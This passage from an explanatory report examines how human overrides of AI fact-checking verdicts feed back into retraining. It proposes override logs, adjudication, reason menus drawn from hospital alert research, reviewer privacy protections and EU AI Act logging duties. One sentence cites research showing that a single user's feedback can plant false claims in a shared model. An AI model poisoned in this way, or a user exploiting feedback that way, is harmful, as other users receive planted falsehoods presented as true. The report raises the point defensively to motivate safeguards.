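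The gap also widened over time. With each retraining, the odds of agreement rose by about 6% for the hidden copy, which was getting better at predicting its user, and by about 11% for the visible one. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that people came to rely on the model more. But part of the growth may have come from training the visible copy on judgements it had already shifted towards its own predictions, which would make later agreement easier. Tiredness could also have contributed, because the visible feed always came last.

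Where people gave reasons for their judgements, the effect of seeing the model's prediction disappeared, and they agreed with visible predictions about as often as with hidden ones (odds ratio 1.06, interval 0.79 to 1.43). Writing a reason may have made people think again, and they changed their judgements more often on tweets they explained. But they mostly chose which tweets to explain and tended to choose those they were already sure about, so the predictions may have been less likely to sway them anyway. The analysis was exploratory and can't separate the two explanations.

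The study measured agreement, not accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the predictions led people to believe more false tweets.

### When a model learns from its own influence

A shared model can get into the same loop. People see its verdict, some of them follow it, and the next version trains on their decisions. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) analyze this loop in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, assuming that each new version perfectly learns the decisions people made with the help of the last one. Under that assumption, the model improves as long as people improve on its answers, gets worse if they make them worse, and stops changing when they do neither.

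The reviewer in the example of 1,000 claims corrected 60% of the model's errors and overruled 5% of its right verdicts. If the model's accuracy is *a*, the next version's is

0.95*a* + 0.6(1 − *a*) = 0.6 + 0.35*a*

A model that starts at 90% accuracy rises to 91.5%, then 92.0%, and levels off at 92.3%. One that starts at 98% falls to 94.3%, then 93.0%, and levels off at the same 92.3%. At that point exactly half of the overrides are right, so they no longer change accuracy.

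Now suppose reviewers have grown used to the model and catch only 20% of its errors, while still overruling 5% of its correct verdicts. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%, then 85.6%, and eventually to 80%. The organisation might not notice, because reviewers accept 93.5% of verdicts at the start of this decline and still accept 92% at the end. The careful reviewer, whose corrections were improving the model, accepted only 89.5%, so anyone who judged the model by how often people agree with it would prefer the loop that is making it worse.

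Sühr and colleagues make the same point about a company that trains a medical model on doctors' diagnoses. Unless the company pays to find out what patients really had, it can't tell whether repeated retraining is making the model better or worse. In their experiment, 1,408 people tried to pack the most valuable items under a weight limit, with suggestions from models of varying quality. People often improved on the suggestion, but sometimes submitted something worse, even though comparing the two was easy. Paying them for better results didn't help. The researchers estimated that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the best possible value, but they didn't carry out the retraining.

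Testing a model on labels that it has influenced inflates its score. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label themes in conversations about topics such as vaccination. Majority labels matched 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when people worked without help, and between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions first. GPT-4's F1 was 0.47 against the unassisted labels, but the same output had an F1 of 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Themes are more open to interpretation than most factual claims, so the inflation in fact-checking is probably smaller.

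### Partisan corrections and personal models

When several people correct the same verdict, their random mistakes partly cancel out. If five people are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. Political mistakes don't cancel out, because supporters of the same candidate may all reject the same true claim in good faith. A model trained on their corrections will learn their bias as fact.

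*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, acting alone, can use feedback to plant false claims in a shared model, which then repeats them to other people. A fact-checking model would be an attractive target because it would label the planted claims as true.

A personal model limits the damage from mistaken corrections to the person who made them, and it can keep their judgements private. But its verdicts may only repeat what that person already thinks. Some of Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' participants worried about echo chambers, and one, who doubted their own ability to tell right from wrong information, said, "I would prefer the truth". Others disliked the idea of a platform deciding for them. A personal model's output should at least have an honest label, such as "You would probably call this false".

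A system can combine a personal model with a shared one, because many corrections are really preferences. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model sort feedback from real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference. In fact-checking, a preference for court documents over news articles can stay in the personal model. A report that the model misread an article belongs in the shared model once someone has checked the report against the article. A low opinion of a newspaper is harder to classify. It seems safest to keep it personal unless the reader can point to stories that the newspaper got wrong.

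### Safeguards before and after training

One safeguard is to give more weight to people with a good track record. If mistakes are independent and there are two labels, the right weight for someone who is correct with probability *h* is log(*h* / (1 − *h*)). The weight is 0 for someone who is right half the time, 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time, and 1.39 for someone who is right 80% of the time, so one person at 80% counts for more than three people at 60%.

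A person's track record has to come from adjudicated claims, because scoring people by how often they agree with the model would give the most weight to those who never check it. A patient manipulator can also build up a good record on easy claims before exploiting it on an important one, so a strong record shouldn't exempt anyone from review.

Adjudicating overrides before training on them is slower but deals with more of the problem. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies this idea to software agents that carry out tasks in simulated text environments. The agent treats a user's correction as a hypothesis, which can influence planning or learning only after evidence supports or contradicts it. DeepFact's auditors did much the same for labels. In a newsroom, a fact-checker without evidence could still change the published verdict on their own authority, but the correction would stay out of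 the training data until someone found a source.

If there isn't time to adjudicate every case, it is better to leave out the unclear ones than to guess. Sühr and colleagues recommend training only on decisions that the organisation has good reason to trust. Kongsilp suggests mixing in verified outcomes and balancing the training across skills, but did not test either remedy in the experiments. For a fact-checking model, balancing would mean ensuring that a month of election corrections doesn't displace what it learned about health claims.

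Finally, developers need test claims that never enter training. These should be randomly selected, have adjudicated blind labels, and include many claims that the current model gets right, since retraining can cause new errors on those. Removing exact duplicates from the training data isn't enough, because if 200 people send in versions of the same rumour and 199 go into training, the last one mostly tests the model's memory.

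The test set also has to be large. With 1,000 claims, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 90% is about 1.9 points either way, which is more than the 1.5-point gain in the example. Running the old and new versions on the same claims makes small differences easier to detect. But if a team tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be partly due to luck, so the team should test the chosen version on a second set of claims before releasing it.

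## What to record about each disagreement

Weighting people by their track record, adjudicating overrides and undoing a bad correction all require a record of what happened at the time. If an override menu saves only the new label, nobody can work out six months later what the model got wrong, whether the person was right or where else the correction was applied.

### One overruled claim, field by field

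Suppose a newsroom's tool reads the headline "Would you bill a child for skipping a party?" and labels the claim about the birthday invoice "not enough evidence". A fact-checker opens the article, sees that it confirms the story and changes the verdict to "true". A full log entry might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | "A five-year-old boy received an invoice for missing a birthday party", with its source and date | Does this verdict fit a similar claim? |
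| Model's verdict and confidence | Not enough evidence, 0.62 | How often is the model right at this confidence? |
| Verdict after fixed rules | No change | Did the model or a rule make the mistake? |
| Versions | Model, prompt, rules and search settings | Does the current version still make this mistake? |
| Evidence | Saved text of four articles, with addresses and retrieval times | What could the model have known? |
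| What the reviewer saw, in order | Claim, model's verdict, headlines, then the first article | Is this a blind label? |
| Reviewer | Code 07, staff fact-checker | Did this person have the authority to change the verdict? |
| Reviewer's verdict | True | How does it differ from the model's? |
| Reason and evidence | Misread evidence: "Paragraph 3 confirms the invoice" | What should the developers fix? |
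| Time | 3 March, 10:42, after 95 seconds | Did new evidence appear before or after the override? |
| Adjudication | 5 March, second fact-checker upheld "true" | Was the override right? |
| Where the correction went | One published article and 14 replies to readers; not in the training data | What has to change if someone reverses it? |

The software has to save the model's answer immediately, because running the model again may produce a different one. Recording the model's version lets developers test a new version on the claims an older one got wrong and see which mistakes remain. Companies sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the log should include the most specific version number available.

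The log should also include the verdict before and after any fixed rules are applied. When rules overturn the model's verdict, as they did in Pavlíček and colleagues' pipeline, someone who saw only the final labels would conclude that the model had abstained, and might spend weeks rewriting the wrong part of the software.

Each record should include the order in which information appeared on the reviewer's screen, which is easily left out and can't be reconstructed later. Without it, developers can't separate blind labels from those that the model influenced. It also helps to record which articles the reviewer opened, although opening an article doesn't prove that the reviewer read it.

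### Why a web address isn't enough

The evidence field should contain the text itself, because a page that was available to the model may not be available to the person who checks its work. *L-MARS* (Yuan and Wang, 2026) studied an AI system that answers legal questions and cites web pages. A second model judged whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for, and a person then judged 65 of the same citations without seeing the model's verdicts.

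Yuan and Wang report that the person could not reach 15 of 20 addresses that the automated judge had reached. The judge had failed to reach ten of the 15 addresses that the person reached. These two descriptions may be swapped, since the sampling plan implies that the 20 addresses were ones the judge had failed to reach. Either way, for 25 of the 65 claims, the judge and the person disagreed about whether the page was available.

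The pages may still have been online, because the judge and the person used different software, network connections and slightly different tests of what counted as unreachable. The sample also deliberately included many problem addresses, so the rate would be lower in ordinary use. But an adjudicator who can't open the article about the invoice can't tell whether the model misread it, and even a page that opens may have changed since the model read it.

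The log should contain the exact text the model received, which may be only a headline or a short extract. If the reviewer read more than that, it should also contain the extra passage. For a phone call, a dated note must suffice.

### Keeping every verdict

The software should never overwrite the model's verdict, because without the original nobody can calculate how often people overrule the model or how often they are right to do so. The simplest way to guarantee this is to keep a list of dated events and only add to it. The model's verdict, the override and the adjudication each get a line, and the page displays the current verdict. Similarly, in Yuan and Wang's human check, an AI assistant suggested provisional labels, a person entered the final ones, and the researchers published both sets so that others could see every change. DeepFact's successive label versions serve the same purpose.

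The log should also include each verdict that nobody overruled, and show whether someone reviewed and accepted it or nobody reviewed it. If the model gives 1,000 verdicts and people review 400 and overrule 40, the override rate among reviewed verdicts is 10%. Software that counts the 600 unreviewed verdicts as accepted would report a rate of 4%, which would make the model look much better than the reviews justify.

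Reviewers sometimes override a verdict wrongly, so they need a way to withdraw an override. The log should record the withdrawal as a new event and keep the original override, because deleting it would remove the mistake from the reviewer's track record and make it harder to learn from. The withdrawal also has to update every copy of the verdict, including the 14 replies in the invoice example. If the override has already been used in training, the log has to identify the model versions trained on it.

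### What hospitals learned from menus of reasons

The reason field is the hardest to design, and hospitals have far more experience with it than newsrooms. Hospital software alerts doctors to problems such as dangerous drug combinations. A doctor who overrides the alert can often choose a reason from a menu, type a comment or do both.

Menus of reasons produce tidy data that may contain very little information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, where staff gave no reason for 37.7% of overridden alerts. They chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which explains very little. They typed a comment for fewer than 0.5%, and 68% of those comments were nonsense such as "Gjgfh".

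A menu can also lack the option people need. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Users overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. The menu offered four possible next steps for the doctor, such as repeating the measurement, plus "other". It had no option for disagreeing with the alert, yet disagreement was a common theme in the 98 comments users typed.

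Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, also found that some options had nothing to do with drug interactions. With others, the doctor promised a later action, such as reducing a dose, and then had to remember to carry it out. A fact-checking menu with the option "will check later" would have the same weakness unless choosing it added the claim to somebody's to-do list.

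### Cranky comments

Free text can reveal faults that a menu of reasons would miss. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) studied 120 alert rules at a Boston hospital group, each with at least ten override comments. A reviewer read up to 50 comments per rule and compared the complaints with patients' records and the rule's logic.

Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken, meaning they had produced at least one alert contrary to their own logic. Another 13 did not account for important information in the patient's record. Together, these 75 faulty rules were more than a quarter of all those in use. One recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking the beta blocker carvedilol, because the software had filed it under a different class of drugs. One user wrote, "He is on beta blocker!" Another rule misfired when a laboratory had entered a word instead of a number for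 potassium. After the hospital fixed that rule, its weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

Aaron and colleagues then tested ways of choosing which rules to investigate first:

| How they ranked the rules | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| At random (expected) | About 12 |
| Comments per alert | 8 |
| Share of comments with words or punctuation suggesting annoyance | 16 |
| Share of comments flagged by a trained classifier | 17 |

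How often people commented on a rule did not predict whether it was faulty, but a simple list of words expressing annoyance worked nearly as well as the classifier. The test probably overstates how well the word list and the classifier work, because both use the wording of comments and the reviewer had also found the faults by reading comments. The reviewer and both methods could have missed a faulty rule that attracted only vague comments.

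The hospital group now emails all of the previous day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this system and a similar one in Nashville, which together collected 623,270 override comments. Many of these comments weren't feedback. In a sample of comments and other feedback, 22% of entries gave an exception or other reason for the override, such as "Patient discharging today", and 10% accepted the alert or supplied the information it required.

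Both sites also put a separate feedback link on every alert. Users left only 2,639 comments through it, but these were more often useful and arrived immediately. When a developer accidentally made a warning about one type of antidepressant appear for every adult patient, complaints came in within minutes of the clinics opening, and the team fixed the error in four hours.

### What may not carry over to fact-checking

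Most of these alerts follow fixed rules. If a rule's drug list omits carvedilol, the rule will fail for every patient who takes it, and a developer can fix it by editing the list. A language model may misread one headline and read the next correctly, and developers can't fix that by editing a single line. The hospital method should therefore work best for the parts of a fact-checking system that resemble alert rules, such as its search settings and the rules that change verdicts. In the Labor Day case, if several people had commented that the verdict contradicted the model's own reasoning, developers would have known which part of the system to check.

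An override also means something different in medicine, where a doctor may agree that two drugs interact and still prescribe both because the patient has no better option. A fact-checker who changes "true" to "false" is disputing the verdict itself, so fact-checking overrides should be easier to score.

An editor can read the comments on 105 overrides in an afternoon, so a newsroom with that many doesn't need an algorithm to find the annoyed ones. A platform with thousands of reviewers is closer to the hospitals' position, including the risk that people in a hurry will enter gibberish such as "Gjgfh" as their comment.

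### A menu for fact-checkers

The hospital evidence favours a short menu combined with a sentence of free text and, where possible, the passage that supports the override. Each option should lead to a different action:

| Reason for the override | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| The model missed evidence | Developers check the search |
| The model misread evidence | Developers add the case to their tests |
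| The software changed or garbled the verdict | Developers check the rules |
| The claim is ambiguous | An editor rewrites or splits the claim |
| Our label scale differs from the model's | Developers change how the labels correspond |
| The facts have changed since the check | The software checks the claim again |
| Other | Somebody reads the comment |

Only the first three reasons indicate that the system made a mistake. Counting ambiguity and differences in label scale as mistakes would make the model look worse than it is, and retraining on them could make it less accurate. If a newsroom uses "misleading" where the model has only "true" and "false", and reviewers enter "false" because it is the nearest option, the model will learn to call accurate statements false.

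The reviewer may choose the wrong reason. Someone who is sure a claim means one thing won't notice that it has another meaning, so the adjudicator should be able to record a different reason next to the original. None of the studies described here tested a menu like this with fact-checkers, so a newsroom would do well to collect free-text reasons for a month and then build the menu from them.

### What the log can measure

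Three measures cover most of what an organisation will want to know:

- The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of verdicts that people reviewed.
- Override precision comes, in practice, from the overrides that adjudication could settle, and the number of ambiguous cases should appear next to it.
- The reversal rate is the share of overrides that somebody later undid.

The reversal rate depends heavily on how many overrides editors re-examine. Suppose an editor re-examines 30 of 105 overrides and reverses nine. That is 9% of all overrides but 30% of those re-examined. If the editor picked the most doubtful ones, even 30% is a poor estimate for the rest. An editor may also reverse an override because of new evidence, in which case the override could have been right when the person made it.

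A low override rate is the most tempting figure to misread. Here are two invented newsrooms that each review 1,000 true-or-false verdicts:

| | First newsroom | Second newsroom |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 20 | 100 |
| Errors that people corrected | 16 | 16 |
| Right verdicts that people overruled | 4 | 4 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Override precision | 80% | 80% |
| Errors left among the acceptances | 4 | 84 |
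| Final accuracy | 99.2% | 91.2% |

The first newsroom has an excellent model and attentive staff, who caught 80% of its errors. The second has a weaker model and staff who caught 16%. Their override rate and override precision are the same, so adjudicating every override wouldn't tell them apart. They differ only in the verdicts that staff accepted. If each newsroom blindly labeled and adjudicated 100 of these, chosen at random, the second should expect to find about nine errors, and the first would probably find none.

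A high override rate can mean that the alerts are often wrong, that people dismiss them out of habit, or both. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, doctors override some types of alert more than 90% of the time, and frequent false alerts can make overriding habitual. Doctors then dismiss correct alerts too.

Comparisons between reviewers need even more care, because override rates depend on which claims each reviewer handles. Suppose two fact-checkers both overrule 20% of verdicts on breaking news and 2% of verdicts on historical dates. If one handles 80 breaking stories and 20 dates, and the other handles the reverse, their override rates are 16.4% and 5.6%, although they treat each topic identically. Hospitals face the same problem. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* notes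 that the override rate of one alert depended on how many patients there were and how ill they were. A newsroom should compare reviewers within a topic, or give them the same random mix of claims.

It should also wait for enough cases, since ten adjudicated overrides say very little about a reviewer.

### Protecting the reviewers

A log detailed enough to calculate each person's override precision can also be used against them. If managers treat overrides as a sign of slow or difficult staff, people will stop overruling the model, and the low override rate will be falsely reassuring.

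There are also threats from outside. PolitiFact (2026) reports that Angie Drobnic Holan, director of the International Fact-Checking Network, told that year's GlobalFact conference that fact-checkers were "under attack by political players". A leaked list of who changed which politician's rating would be very useful to those players.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on the records that AI agents leave, recommends that organisations limit what logs are used for, who can see them and how long they are kept. A newsroom can start by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. Developers need to know that a staff fact-checker thought the model misread paragraph 3, but they rarely need to know who it was. In an office with three fact-checkers, though, a code and a topic may be enough to identify someone, so limiting access matters more there.

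Free-text comments need a separate check for sensitive information. *Why do users override alerts?* used a language model to summarise doctors' comments, but first had to filter out entries that appeared to contain passwords. A fact-checker's comment could also name a confidential source. The International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* normally requires enough detail about sources for readers to replicate a check, but makes an exception where naming a source would endanger them. The log needs a way to mark such evidence before anyone shares or publishes an entry.

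### Telling readers about a correction

An override before publication is part of ordinary editing, and readers don't need to hear about it. Once a verdict is public, replacing it because it was wrong is a correction. Under the network's code, signatories must make corrections openly, so quietly changing a label in the software wouldn't be enough. They must also try to ensure that people who saw the original see the corrected version. Their policies must explain how they handle major mistakes, especially those that change a conclusion.

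Published corrections often leave out details that a log could easily supply. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) examined the 62 members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. Between January 2024 and mid-October 2025, 42 of them published 490 corrections and 19 published none. In a random sample of 299 corrections, only 18.7% changed the verdict or the method behind it, and most of the others were minor updates or fixes to typing errors. More than a third (37.5%) did not explain what had caused the error or update, and about two-thirds did not identify who was responsible. These figures measure openness, not accuracy, because an organisation that published no corrections may have made no mistakes or admitted none.

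Brautović and colleagues suggest that every notice include the date, the type of error, the responsible party and a short explanation. If the newsroom had already published "not enough evidence" for the birthday claim, its notice could read: "On 3 March we changed this verdict to 'true'. Our first check relied on a headline and missed the confirmation in the article." The responsible party can be the organisation, which protects the individual reviewer. Of the 299 corrections, 86 named the organisation and only two named a journalist.

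### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The European Union's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight, but they apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) sets out two related duties under the Act. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and Article 26 requires the organisation using it to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

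None of these duties applies yet. A regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (Cooley, 2026).

Most fact-checking tools will probably never fall under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act is a closed list, and its nearest entry covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) applies this entry based on the provider's intention rather than the system's effect, so a tool that labels a candidate's claim "false" isn't high-risk just because it may well change votes. The draft also places media outlets outside this entry in many cases and excludes systems whose only function is to inform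 the public objectively.

The answer could be different for a party that builds a "fact-checker" to win over voters, or for an outlet that adds a feature recommending which party to support. The same software could also fall under another entry if a company sold it to the police for judging the reliability of evidence. Adding an override button would not take any of these systems out of the high-risk category, because under the draft guidelines human involvement does not affect a system's intended purpose. The guidelines could still change, and the European Partnership for Democracy expects the final version by the end of 2026 (*Intentionality Unlocked*, 2026).

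Where the rules do apply, they require less than the invoice entry contains. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection rules, provides otherwise. Article 12 requires a record of who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd.

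Researchers disagree somewhat about whether such a minimal log is enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that it isn't for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. It proposes also recording when people exercised oversight and who made the final decision. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of Article 12, but points out that the same log can fail to show that anyone was able to oversee the system, which is the subject of Article 14. This second reading is closer to the wording of the law. A newsroom outside the Act has the same problem, because it can't tell from a list of model outputs and times whether a person had a real chance to disagree.

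A technical standard may eventually settle some of the details. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), covers what AI systems should be able to log and how to structure the information. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026, and Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it was still in the final-draft stage. The European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 is planned for June 2027. A separate European logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, is planned for May 2027, which would leave developers of high-risk systems about six months to adopt it before the first deadline.
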